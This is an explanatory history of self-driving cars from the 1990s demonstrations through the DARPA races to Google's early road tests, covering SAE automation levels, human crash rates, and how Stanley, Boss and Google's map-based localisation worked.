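# Self-driving cars: the twenty years between the first demonstrations and driverless service

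## What a car must do to drive without a human

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do the driver's job. University laboratories in Germany and the United States built experimental ones in the 1980s, and carmakers and technology companies later took up the work. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. Robot cars finished a desert race in 2005 and a course through a mock city in 2007, but paid rides with nobody at the wheel became common only between 2024 and 2026. Judging that delay requires some idea of what driving involves and how well people do it.

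### The driving task

When a delivery van is double-parked in its lane on a city street, with a double yellow line on the other side, a self-driving car must decide whether to wait or cross the line. Its software first has to sense the surroundings. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) supply raw measurements, from which the software must pick out the van, the kerb and a cyclist coming up behind. It must also locate the car to well within a lane's width. Many systems do this by matching sensor readings against a high-definition map, which is a detailed, pre-recorded map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. The software then predicts whether the van is about to pull away and whether an oncoming car will slow down. It uses these predictions to choose a path and a speed, and controls the steering, brakes and accelerator so that the car follows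 the path. The cycle repeats many times a second.

An error at one stage of this chain affects the stages after it. If the software mistakes the van for a vehicle waiting at a red light, the car will stay behind it indefinitely, even if it controls its brakes perfectly.

Regulators call all this the dynamic driving task. In the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in 2026, the term covers steering, speed control, detecting and classifying objects, planning manoeuvres, responding to events, using the horn and indicators, and gesturing to other road users. It doesn't include choosing a destination. Engineers mastered steering and speed control first. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee that maintains the field's standard vocabulary, called watching the road and reacting to it "the tough part" in an SAE International interview,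 *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). Engineers call this part object and event detection and response.

### Levels of automation

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes a vocabulary for driving automation in a document called J3016. The April 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, and both US federal and Californian rules cite it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, restates Levels 1 to 5 in plainer words in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes.

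| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or steps in for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives, fully engaged |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed together in some circumstances | Drives, fully engaged |
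| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Stays ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving within a limited domain, with no human standing by | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving in all circumstances | Rides as a passenger |

For the history of driverless cars, the difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most. A Level 2 car can steer, brake and accelerate by itself for an hour, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. Wendling's example in 2021 was Super Cruise, a hands-free feature from General Motors. Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to act immediately, for example if something falls off the truck ahead. The car uses a camera pointed at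 the driver's face to enforce this attention.

At Level 4 nobody has to watch. If a sensor fails, or the car reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle, the system must bring the car to a stable stop by itself, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. A Level 3 car may sometimes manage that too. Wendling gave the example of a failure on a bridge with no hard shoulder, where a Level 3 system may hand control to the person in the seat but a Level 4 system must handle the failure itself.

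Some suppliers advertise "Level 2-Plus" systems, a label Wendling rejected ("There are no in-betweens!"). The objection has a practical basis. Even if a system rarely fails, a person must pay attention all the time, because nobody knows in advance when it will fail. The benefit of removing the driver therefore comes all at once, when failures are rare enough that nobody needs to watch for them, and a developer can improve a system for years without reaching that point.

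The levels also describe what a system is designed to do, not how well it does it. SAE International assigns each level by the role the designers intend for the human, so someone who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver. NHTSA likewise counts a prototype as an automated driving system if its makers intend it to become one, even if a human sits ready to correct it. A Level 4 prototype can therefore make more mistakes per mile than a Level 2 product.

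A system's operational design domain is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather and sometimes times of day in which its makers designed it to drive. A feature that parks an empty car in a multi-storey car park qualifies as Level 4, and so does a robotaxi service across a large city. A Level 5 system has no such limits. Developers can make the problem much easier by shrinking the domain, which is one reason a service in a few sunny suburbs and a car that can go anywhere are such different achievements.

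### People who help

Before a company removes the human, it tests with a safety driver, a trained person in the vehicle who watches the system and takes over when needed. The California DMV requires this person to sit in the driver's seat, hold the right licence and be able to take control immediately. Driverless (or rider-only) operation begins when no human in the vehicle is responsible for controlling it.

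People may still be involved remotely. Suppose the car behind the double-parked van stops and signals the operations centre. A worker there might steer it past the van with a joystick and a video link. This is remote driving, which in Wendling's account makes the vehicle Level 3. Or the worker might send an instruction that in effect permits the car to cross the yellow line, and let the car carry out the manoeuvre. This is remote assistance, in which a driverless car asks for help and a person elsewhere gives it advice or instructions. Remote assistance is compatible with Level 4 because the car still does the real-time driving.

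Remote assistance works well for a car that is stuck and has stopped. It helps much less when the software has misread the road and the car is still driving at 40 miles an hour, because a remote worker would usually notice too late to advise it. Companies' reports to regulators only partly show how often cars request help.

### How well people drive

People drive more safely than the news suggests. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) has the latest full set of US crash figures. Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles that year, and the last column shows those miles divided by the number of events.

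| Event | Number in 2024 | Per 100 million miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million |
| Crash with a non-fatal injury | 1,676,700 | 51 | 1.96 million |
| Police-reported crash of any severity | 6,180,241 | 188 | 533,000 |

Suppose an automated car needs human help an average of once every 1,000 miles, at random. A film crew that rides along for an hour at 30 miles an hour has about a 97 percent chance of seeing no failures, in which case the film will make the car look like a finished product. But human drivers go 533 times as far between police-reported crashes as this car goes between failures, nearly 2,000 times as far between injury crashes, and about 84,000 times as far between deaths.

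The first of those factors makes people look like slightly safer drivers than they are, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The National Safety Council (NSC) puts the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2024 at about 10.9 million, or one for every 301,000 miles that a vehicle travels. This rate is the fairer comparison for a single car, and it lowers the factor to about 300. Drivers also don't report every crash to the police. With the council's estimate of unreported crashes included, a vehicle is in a crash about every 141,000 miles, and the factor falls to 141.

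A more serious objection is that a car that needs help would not always have crashed without it. Many of the imaginary car's failures would only have blocked a lane and annoyed other drivers. This objection is fair, and it greatly changes the size of the gap. If one failure in ten would have led to a police-reported crash without the human, the car is about 30 times worse than the average driver. It would match the average driver if only one failure in 300 led to such a crash. Nobody can work out the actual proportion from a film or a count of failures.

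The film is even weaker evidence than the 97 percent implies. A far worse car that needs help every 30 miles would complete the same hour without help more than a third of the time, so a crew willing to shoot three takes would probably get at least one that showed no problems. An hour of driving can distinguish a hopeless system from a promising one, but it takes far longer to distinguish a promising system from a human driver. At 30 miles an hour, a single car needs about 10,000 hours to cover 301,000 miles, and about 320 years of continuous driving to cover the distance that corresponds to one death.

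The human figures are averages over everyone, including drunk drivers and motorcyclists. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30 percent of the deaths in 2024, so a robotaxi that equalled the average would be a worse driver than a sober, careful person. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), deaths per 100 million miles rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to an estimated 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than over the whole year. The rate varies more by state than by year, with estimates for the first quarter of 2026 ranging from 0.38 in Alaska to 1.60 in Mississippi. National rates can show orders of magnitude, but a fair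 test of a fleet in one city needs a human benchmark from the same streets.

### Demonstrations and services

In the 1990s, an automated car from engineer Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich drove on public roads from Germany to Denmark. Daimler paid for the work but later lost interest and cut the funding. Dave Roos, writing for History.com, gives the distance as more than 1,050 miles and the top speed as 111 miles an hour. Neither figure measures how often a person had to step in.

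The American drive of July 1995 is better documented. Carnegie Mellon University researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem took a converted Pontiac minivan called Navlab 5 from Pittsburgh to San Diego under the slogan "No Hands Across America". According to a team member's account in The Robot Report, the vehicle drove itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent.

The car "drove itself" only in the sense that it steered. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*, a program called RALPH found the road in video images and worked out which way to steer, while the researchers handled the throttle and brake. Under today's definitions, that is Level 1. Freeman (2017), in *The long road to autonomous vehicles*, wrote that the vehicle had navigated without human intervention for 98 percent of the journey. The percentage was right, but the description omitted the researchers'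 control of speed. They decided throughout how fast to go and when to stop, which involved much of the detection and response that Wendling would call the tough part a quarter of a century later.

Even the steering was far less reliable than a human driver's. The people on board steered for the remaining 52 miles, about one mile in every 55. *AVCS Research at Carnegie Mellon University*, an abstract from the same laboratory, reports that vehicles drove over 90 miles on public roads without human intervention, a remarkable distance for the time. The average American vehicle now goes more than 3,000 times as far between police-reported crashes.

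A demonstration shows that a car can drive itself at least once, on a route and day its makers choose, generally with an expert on hand. To run a service, a company must carry strangers on the trips they ask for, day after day, and somebody has to answer for the failures. California has written this difference into law. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that, under rules approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it may apply to deploy. For ordinary cars, each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing. Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle, but the California DMV forbids the company to accept payment for the ride.

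Fifty thousand miles of driving is much better evidence than a film, but it is still too little to show whether a car drives as safely as a person. An average human driver would cover that distance without a police-reported crash about 85 percent of the time, and a driver who crashes five times as often would still do so about 44 percent of the time. This is presumably why the state's rules provide for a safety case as well as test mileage. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

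The length of the delay therefore depends partly on which events mark its start and end. It could start with the drives of the 1990s or the races of 2005 and 2007. It could end with the first ride without a safety driver, the first such ride that a stranger paid for, or the point when such rides became ordinary in several cities. In a Carnegie Mellon University article, Pomerleau recalled that in 1995 the team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. He estimated that commercial self-driving cars were still five or ten years away, and thought the prediction "wasn't that far off".

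## The DARPA races, 2004 to 2007

In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the US Defense Department, held a race for vehicles with nobody aboard, unlike Navlab 5, which had carried two researchers on its drive to San Diego in 1995. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and few people in the field expected the existing research programmes to meet that goal. DARPA hoped a cash prize would bring in newcomers.

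### Two races in the desert

The first Grand Challenge, on 13 March 2004, offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles qualified, but only eight got past the starting gate, according to AFCEA, a US defence-electronics association. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, at 7.32 miles (some accounts give 7.4), before it took a hairpin bend too fast. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that one rival hit a fence and another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush.

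DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles of desert near Primm, Nevada. Applications rose from 106 to 195, and 23 vehicles started. Five covered the whole distance. Stanford University's Stanley, a converted Volkswagen Touareg, won in 6 hours 54 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm and H1ghlander took 7:05 and 7:14, and Kat-5, from an insurance company in Louisiana, took 7:30. TerraMax, a 15-ton truck, finished in 12 hours 51 minutes, over the ten-hour limit.

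The rules removed much of what makes driving hard. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 GPS points, with a speed limit and a permitted width for each stretch, so no vehicle had to choose a route. Nobody could drive the course in advance, but it had no moving obstacles, as *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) notes. When a fast vehicle caught a slow one, officials paused the slow one by radio and the other passed it as it would a parked car. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the winning team's technical account, describes the race as mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed.

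Most of the vehicles failed that test. According to the distances in DARPA's report, the vehicles drove about 1,110 miles in total and 18 of them dropped out, an average of one for every 62 miles. More than half the starters went 26 miles or less.

### How Stanley found the road

DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could cover the route, so the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem. Five lasers on Stanley's roof pointed down at slightly different angles, each measuring a line across the ground ahead. As the car moved, these lines built up a three-dimensional picture of the terrain. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby readings differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres. It marked squares with readings but no such pair as drivable, and those without readings as unknown.

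On its own, this rule worked badly. To place a reading on the map, the software had to know the car's tilt at that moment. An error of half a degree moves a point 30 metres away up or down by about 26 centimetres, enough to make flat road look like an obstacle. On terrain the team had already labelled, the rule marked 12.6 percent of the drivable ground as obstacles. Equipment that measured tilt more accurately would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

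The team noticed that the estimate of tilt drifted gradually, so two readings taken almost together shared nearly the same error, which cancelled out when the software compared them. The error cancelled less completely when the readings were further apart in time, so Thrun and colleagues modelled the height difference between two readings as a normal distribution whose variance grew in proportion to the time between them. The software marked an obstacle only if, allowing for drift, the probability of a step above the critical height passed a threshold. A 20-centimetre step between simultaneous readings was probably a rock, but between readings taken well apart in time it could easily be drift.

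The team tuned the critical height, the threshold and the other settings by having a person drive only over clear ground. The software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacles. It then changed one setting at a time and kept the changes that brought its output closer to these labels. Many of the side labels were wrong, because much of the desert beside the road was flat, but nobody had to label the data by hand. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacles fell from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent. The share of the roadside marked as obstacles fell only from 22.6 to 22.0 percent, so the improvement did not come from ignoring obstacles in general.

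The lasers had a reliable range of only about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 mph. The team thought it needed 35. A colour camera had a longer range, but dust, light and changes of surface kept altering the look of the road, so no fixed description of it would work. Stanley instead used the lasers to train the camera during the drive:

1. The software chose a patch of ground, typically 10 to 20 metres ahead, that the lasers had found drivable.
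2. It located the same patch in the camera image and summarised the colours there as a few statistical clusters (a mixture of Gaussians).
3. It classed pixels elsewhere as road if their colours were close to one of these clusters and they connected to the patch. This often extended the map to 70 metres.
4. It adjusted the clusters slowly as the light changed, and added new ones when the surface changed.

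In one qualifying run Stanley went from pavement onto grass, and the camera system adapted in less than a second.

Stanley's team did not trust the camera enough to steer by it. If the camera found no clear road within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on the lasers. Even so, the camera may have decided the race. Thrun and colleagues estimated that without it Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes, which was Sandstorm's time.

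Ten times a second, Stanley's planner compared gentle and sharp sideways shifts from a smoothed version of DARPA's route and chose the best one. On Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain road near the end, Stanley drove an average of 66 centimetres to the right of the official centre line. The team thought a car that only followed the GPS points would probably not have finished.

In December 2004 a person had to intervene about once a mile during Stanley's testing. By July 2005 it was once every 20 miles, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event had no failures. This was rapid progress, but a car that fails every 200 miles on average would still have about a one-in-eight chance of driving 418 miles without a failure. Early in the race the laser data stalled 17 times, which put phantom obstacles on the map, and Stanley swerved hard four times. One swerve took it onto the roadside bank,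 which happened to be drivable. Thrun and colleagues wrote that Stanley could not drive in traffic or distinguish tall grass from rocks.

### A race in a mock city

DARPA added traffic in its next race, the Urban Challenge. On 3 November 2007, vehicles with nobody aboard drove a series of missions on the streets of a closed air force base in Victorville, California. They had to obey the state's traffic rules and finish within six hours. Of the 89 teams that registered, 11 reached the final, where about 50 human-driven cars shared the 53-mile course with the driverless vehicles (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, 2008). Six driverless vehicles finished, three of them without human intervention.

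| Vehicle | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | Carnegie Mellon, General Motors and partners | First, 4 h 10 min |
| Junior | Stanford | Second, 4 h 29 min |
| Odin | Virginia Tech | Third, 4 h 37 min |
| Talos | MIT | Fourth, about 6 h |
| Little Ben | Pennsylvania and Lehigh | Finished, over 6 h |
| Skynet | Cornell | Finished, over 6 h |
| Caroline | Braunschweig | Out after a collision |
| Knight Rider | Central Florida | Out after an incident with a building |
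| TerraMax | Oshkosh | Out after an incident with a building |
| XAV-250 | Honeywell and partners | Froze at an intersection |
| AnnieWAY | Karlsruhe | Froze at the entrance to a traffic circle |

MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet collided at low speed, but both went on to finish. Urmson and colleagues counted this as the only collision between vehicles, but Caroline's race also ended in a collision with another vehicle, at a traffic circle. The MIT and Cornell teams investigated their crash together. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) described it as one of the first between full-sized autonomous road vehicles and traced its causes to the design of both systems.

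The robots also got in each other's way. In Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, a reporter describes Cornell's car coming up behind stopped vehicles at an intersection, pausing, pulling out to pass and then freezing. The reporter guesses that the car's software had mistaken the queue for obstacles.

### How Boss handled an intersection

Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe, ran modular driving software. Its makers built stages such as perception, prediction and planning separately, and fixed what information each stage would pass on. Suppose Boss has to turn left from a side street with a stop sign onto a road where traffic doesn't stop, while another car waits at a stop sign opposite.

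Boss first had to work out its own position. Its GPS unit was accurate to about 10 centimetres at best, but overhanging branches could interrupt the correction signal, which then took half an hour to return. Boss therefore used lasers pointed at the road to detect the painted lane markings, which are brighter than the surface around them. The software shifted its estimate of the car's position until the markings fit a map that the team had drawn from aerial photographs. In one test with metal caps over the GPS antennas, Boss stayed in its lane for more than three and a half miles.

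The perception stage then looks for other traffic with lasers and radars, some of them on pods that swivel to cover the crossing road. Separate software for each type of sensor proposes possible vehicles, and a fusion program merges the proposals into one list of positions, sizes and speeds. Boss treats anything that has recently moved in a lane or car park as a vehicle, whatever it looks like, and puts the rest on a map of fixed obstacles. The software predicts that vehicles on a road will follow the lanes, and makes several predictions where a driver could go more than one way.

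A route planner has already selected the left turn. It represents the road network as a graph, in which points along the lanes are nodes and the legal moves between them are links. The cost of each link depends on its distance, expected travel time and complexity. The planner works out the cheapest route to the next checkpoint from every point, so if Boss misses the turn, the new best route is immediately available. When Boss finds a road blocked, the planner adds a penalty c to the cost of that road:

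c = p × 2^(−a/h)

Here p is the initial penalty, a is the time since Boss last detected the blockage, and h is the time the penalty takes to halve. As the penalty shrinks, the planner becomes more likely to send Boss back to check whether the road has cleared.

The behaviour stage applies the traffic rules. It draws a zone around each stop line, reaching 3 metres back along the lane, and records when a front bumper first enters it. The earliest arrival goes first. The software treats a car to the right as having arrived about half a second earlier than it did, so it yields to the right in near-ties. It records arrival times by zone instead of following individual cars through the intersection, because a tracked car could briefly vanish from the list or split into several objects.

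If the car opposite arrived later, Boss has priority over it but must still find a gap in the moving traffic. For each lane it will cross, the software calculates the gap it needs:

T(required) = T(action) + T(delay) + T(spacing)

T(action) is the time to get through the intersection from a standstill, T(delay) is the system's longest reaction time, and T(spacing) is the minimum time between vehicles. For the lane Boss is joining, the software replaces T(action) with the time needed to reach the speed of traffic, if that is longer. It then adds one standard deviation to the next car's measured speed as a precaution, and divides the car's distance by the result to estimate when it will arrive.

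Suppose the turn takes 5 seconds, the delay is 0.5 seconds and the spacing is 1 second, so Boss needs 6.5 seconds. A car 80 metres away at a measured 12 metres a second would arrive in 6.7 seconds, which seems long enough. But if the speed measurement has a standard deviation of 1 metre a second, the software uses a speed of 13, the car arrives in 6.2 seconds, and Boss waits. Boss also moves only after a large enough gap has stayed open for one second, in case an approaching car has dropped off the list.

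The motion planner now receives the destination lane as its goal. It uses a model of how the Tahoe can move to generate possible paths to points spaced slightly apart from side to side. It scores the paths on smoothness, closeness to obstacles and distance from the lane's centre, then sends the best one to the steering and speed controls.

If the turn fails, recovery software first lets Boss manoeuvre anywhere in the intersection, then looks for another route. As a last resort, if Boss has not moved a metre in five minutes, the software picks a random spot nearby and drives there.

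Dividing the software into separate stages made mistakes easier to trace. During a qualifying run, Boss stopped for about 20 seconds and then crossed the centre line. The team had drawn some lanes with the wrong shape, so the prediction software wrongly predicted that other cars would enter Boss's lane, and the planner calculated that there was no room to continue. The planner had worked correctly with bad information. In the final, Boss waited at a stop line behind a car that had already left, because one planning routine used an out-of-date list of vehicles. It eventually made a U-turn and drove an extra 1.7 miles.

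The stages also discard information. The behaviour software receives a stopped object as little more than a rectangle with a speed, so Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a car. Urmson and colleagues concluded that human-level driving in cities would need a richer description of the world. Later developers replaced many of these stages with learned systems.

### What the course supplied and left out

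| Feature | The 2007 course |
|---|---|
| Map | DARPA supplied a road-network file 24 hours ahead, and teams could add detail from aerial photographs |
| Destination | Teams received an ordered list of checkpoints five minutes before the start |
| Traffic | About 50 human-driven cars, which DARPA operated, and up to ten other robots |
| Speed | Boss could drive at up to 30 mph; speed limits often held it to 20–22 mph, and it averaged 14 |
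| Pedestrians | None |
| Cyclists | The rules listed bicycles among the objects to avoid, but the traffic consisted of motor vehicles |
| Traffic lights | None |
| Weather | The rules required cars to cope with rain and fog, but the final was a single day in the desert |
| Safety | DARPA could pause a robot by radio |

Leaving out pedestrians and traffic lights mattered more than keeping speeds low. Driving faster would mostly have required longer-range sensors and earlier braking, but handling pedestrians and traffic lights would have required abilities that Boss lacked. It had no category for a person about to step off a kerb, and it relied mostly on lasers and radar, which can't distinguish a red light from a green one.

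Boss also had more trouble in the final than its winning time suggests. Urmson and colleagues identified three occasions when the car might have asked a human for help, or about one every 18 miles, and estimated that help would have saved 15 minutes. The team had tested Boss on more than 250 driving scenarios, but warned that developers could too easily "teach to the test" and said that verifying urban driving systems remained an unsolved problem.

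### What observers concluded

Tony Tether, DARPA's director, said after the 2004 race that it "didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course", according to Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004). He had wanted to spark interest in the field. *Scientific American* called the race "a resounding success" on similar grounds. These claims were convenient, since the best run had covered only seven miles, but the next race supported them. At least 21 of its 23 starters beat the 2004 record.

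According to Vision Systems Design's *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge*, the 2005 race "proved that autonomous vehicles can travel long distances over difficult terrain" at military speeds. The race did show that this was possible, since four of the finishers averaged between 17.5 and 19.1 mph, within the 15 to 20 mph range that DARPA considered realistic. But 18 vehicles never finished, so it did not show that an army could rely on such vehicles. Thrun (2006), in *A Personal Account of the Development of Stanley*, claimed less, calling the car a step towards a technology that might "one day" change people's lives.

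After the 2007 race, Urmson and colleagues predicted a bright and not too distant future for autonomous vehicles. In *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, three other participants, Campbell, How and Murray, stressed the long-term research that remained. The race showed for the first time that a car with nobody aboard could apply right-of-way rules among other moving vehicles for four hours. But only three of the 11 finalists completed 53 miles without human intervention, roughly what one would expect from cars that failed every 40 miles on average. The race was therefore weak evidence that a driverless service was close.

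R&D World links the races to the driverless cars now on the streets of Austin, San Francisco and Shanghai. Much of that link comes from competitors who went on working on self-driving cars. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the car project it began in 2009.

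## Google's cars, from first road tests to driverless rides, 2009 to 2020

The engineers who started Google's self-driving car project in 2009 had two goals. Dmitri Dolgov, one of the first members, recalled in Waymo's *EmTech Digital Recap* (2019) that they wanted to drive 100,000 miles on public roads under automated control, more than anyone had done before. (The project later became the company Waymo.) Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, set the second goal, which was to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California with no human intervention. VentureBeat reported that the routes included the Golden Gate Bridge, the bends of Lombard Street in San Francisco, and El Camino Real, a boulevard with more than 200 traffic lights.

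The team finished the first route in December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). By October 2010, when Google announced the project, its cars had covered 140,000 miles. Each carried a trained safety driver at the wheel and a software engineer in the passenger seat, according to eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*.

Unlike the Urban Challenge course, these routes had traffic lights and ordinary traffic. The runs were still demonstrations, because each route needed only one clean run. The ten clean runs made up less than 1 percent of the miles the cars had driven by October 2010. Ten years later, Waymo concluded that demonstration videos are fun to make, but that the real challenge is scaling to millions of safe rides.

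### Driving with a map

Before Google's cars could drive a route themselves, a person had to drive it in a test car and use the car's sensors to make a high-definition map, as Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* reported. The cars then used the map to work out where they were.

Researchers at Stanford had already published a way to do this in *Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments* (Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun, 2007). Boss, the winner of the Urban Challenge, had used lasers to find painted lane markings, while the Stanford method used the whole road surface. A lidar can measure how strongly each patch of ground reflects infrared light, as well as how far away it is. Paint, asphalt and repairs reflect different amounts, so every stretch of road has its own pattern, which looks the same to the lidar in sun and shade.

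Levinson and Thrun improved the method in *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps* (2010). A car with a 64-beam lidar first drives the street, preferably several times. Software lines up the recordings, corrects for differences between the beams, and divides the ground into squares 15 centimetres across. For each square it stores the average brightness and the standard deviation, which measures how much the brightness varied. Passing vehicles smear the map, but they also raise the standard deviation of the squares they cross.

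When a car later drives the same street, its software builds a small grid of the same kind from live lidar readings. GPS supplies a rough position. The software tries the live grid at every position within a few metres of that, in 15-centimetre steps, and scores how well each live square agrees with the map square beneath it:

score = exp(−(m − z)² / (2(s + t)²))

Here m and z are the average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, in the map and the live data, and s and t are their standard deviations. If the map has 60, the live reading is 80 and both standard deviations are 5, the score is 0.14, which counts heavily against that position. If traffic has blurred the map square and raised its standard deviation to 35, the same mismatch scores 0.88 and hardly matters. The software multiplies the scores of all the squares, allowing for errors they have in common, and gives extra weight to positions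 near the GPS reading and its own previous estimate. It then averages the positions, giving the most probable ones more weight, to keep the estimate from jumping about. It does this ten times a second.

Levinson and Thrun mapped a large city block in July and drove around it again in dense traffic in September. The car's GPS and motion sensors were typically wrong by 66 centimetres sideways, and matching to the map cut this to 9. The error along the road fell from 87 centimetres to 12. The sideways error matters because a car 1.9 metres wide has less than 60 centimetres to spare on each side of a 10-foot lane. With the new method, the Stanford car steered itself around a four-mile loop with 10-foot lanes in rush-hour traffic at the first attempt. Levinson and Thrun warned that severe changes in the weather or the surroundings could still make the method fail.

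Sebastian Thrun also worked at Google and announced its car project in 2010. Google's cars used the same general approach. Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) describes software that matched live sensor data to a stored map and located the car to within 10 centimetres.

Google's mapping team then labelled the recorded shapes, marking driveways, fire hydrants and intersections, the height of kerbs, and the exact position of each traffic light and stop sign. By 2020 the maps also included speed limits and local rules. In San Francisco's safety zones, for example, a car may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 mph unless a sign indicates otherwise (Waymo, 2020).

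All this simplified what the software had to do. The cameras only had to detect the colour of a traffic light, because the map already gave its position. The map also included stop signs on side streets, so the software could detect the danger early if another car was speeding towards one. And since the map contained everything permanent, the software could mainly process whatever differed from it.

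Most of these differences are ordinary traffic. A writer at Robohub argued that an outdated map would not make a car drive into a barrier, because the sensors always detect cars and pedestrians that are not on the map, and the car has to avoid those anyway. Interpreting a difference is harder. A row of cones may mean that the car has to merge, while the hundreds of mannequins that Waymo's mapping cars came across outside shops in Los Angeles's Fashion District are not pedestrians about to cross the street.

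Google's software handled some changes much better than others. MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014) listed what the cars would do, with details from Chris Urmson, who had led Boss's team and was then directing Google's team.

| Change since the car's map was made | What Google's car did in 2014 |
|---|---|
| New stop sign | Detected it in almost all cases, according to Google |
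| New four-way stop | Might slow down and drive very cautiously |
| New traffic light | Did not obey it, though it still braked for traffic and obstacles |
| New pole or sign | Sent an alert and data to the mapping team |
| Pothole, or open manhole without cones | Did not detect it |

The new traffic light is the dangerous case, because a car that brakes only for what it can detect may run the red light before it detects someone crossing the junction.

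Making the maps also took a lot of work. A special vehicle had to drive down each street several times, and then computers and people went through the data metre by metre. By August 2014 Google had mapped only a few thousand of the country's millions of miles of road. The Stanford maps needed about 10 megabytes a mile, or 10 terabytes for a million miles, so storage was not the obstacle. The Robohub writer thought the labour was affordable too, because mapping a road costs almost nothing compared with building one.

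Events up to 2020 mostly support that view. By then Waymo had automated most of its map updating and had experience mapping in more than 25 US cities, but it offered driverless rides to the public in only one metropolitan area. The cars needed a map of an area before they could drive there, but they needed more than a map to drive there without a human driver.

### The drivers who stopped watching

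Google at first considered selling a much less ambitious system that would drive itself on highways and leave all other driving to the driver. John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, said the company had seen this as a quick way to get to market, according to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*.

In the autumn of 2012 Google lent Lexus cars with this feature to employees outside the team. They drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and then switched the system on. Google had them sign forms promising to pay attention all the time and told them that cameras would record them. Urmson later said that 140 employees had tested the cars (Fortune, 2016).

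They liked the cars and stopped watching the road. At 65 mph, one man turned around to look for his laptop on the back seat, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). Videos the company released in 2017 showed others putting on makeup, using their phones and sleeping at up to 56 mph.

A warning from the car would not have solved the problem, because a distracted driver needs time to understand what is happening. Google cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers took five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers about 500 to 750 feet in five to eight seconds, and nearly a third of a mile in 17.

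Accounts of the decision to drop the product differ a little. According to a Reuters report quoted by CleanTechnica (2017), Krafcik said the company gave it up a couple of days after an employee fell asleep, but he did not join until two years after the filmed tests of 2013. In a less dramatic account from 2015, Google said the team had spent some time on ways to keep drivers alert and also wanted to serve people who can't drive. By May 2014, Google was announcing that its future cars would have no steering wheel.

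Without a person supervising, the software had to be far more reliable. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 3,000 miles, and the person in the driver's seat catches 99 out of 100. The car then crashes about once every 300,000 miles, which is roughly how far the average American vehicle goes between police-reported crashes. With nobody to catch the mistakes, the software would have to be 100 times as reliable to match that rate. It would also have to handle merging and city streets, which the freeway product left to the driver.

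But the person supervising the car may relax. If they then catch only nine mistakes out of ten, the crash rate rises tenfold, which cancels out a tenfold improvement in the software. Krafcik said in 2019 that the system was so advanced that drivers "became too comfortable, too quickly", according to Business Insider.

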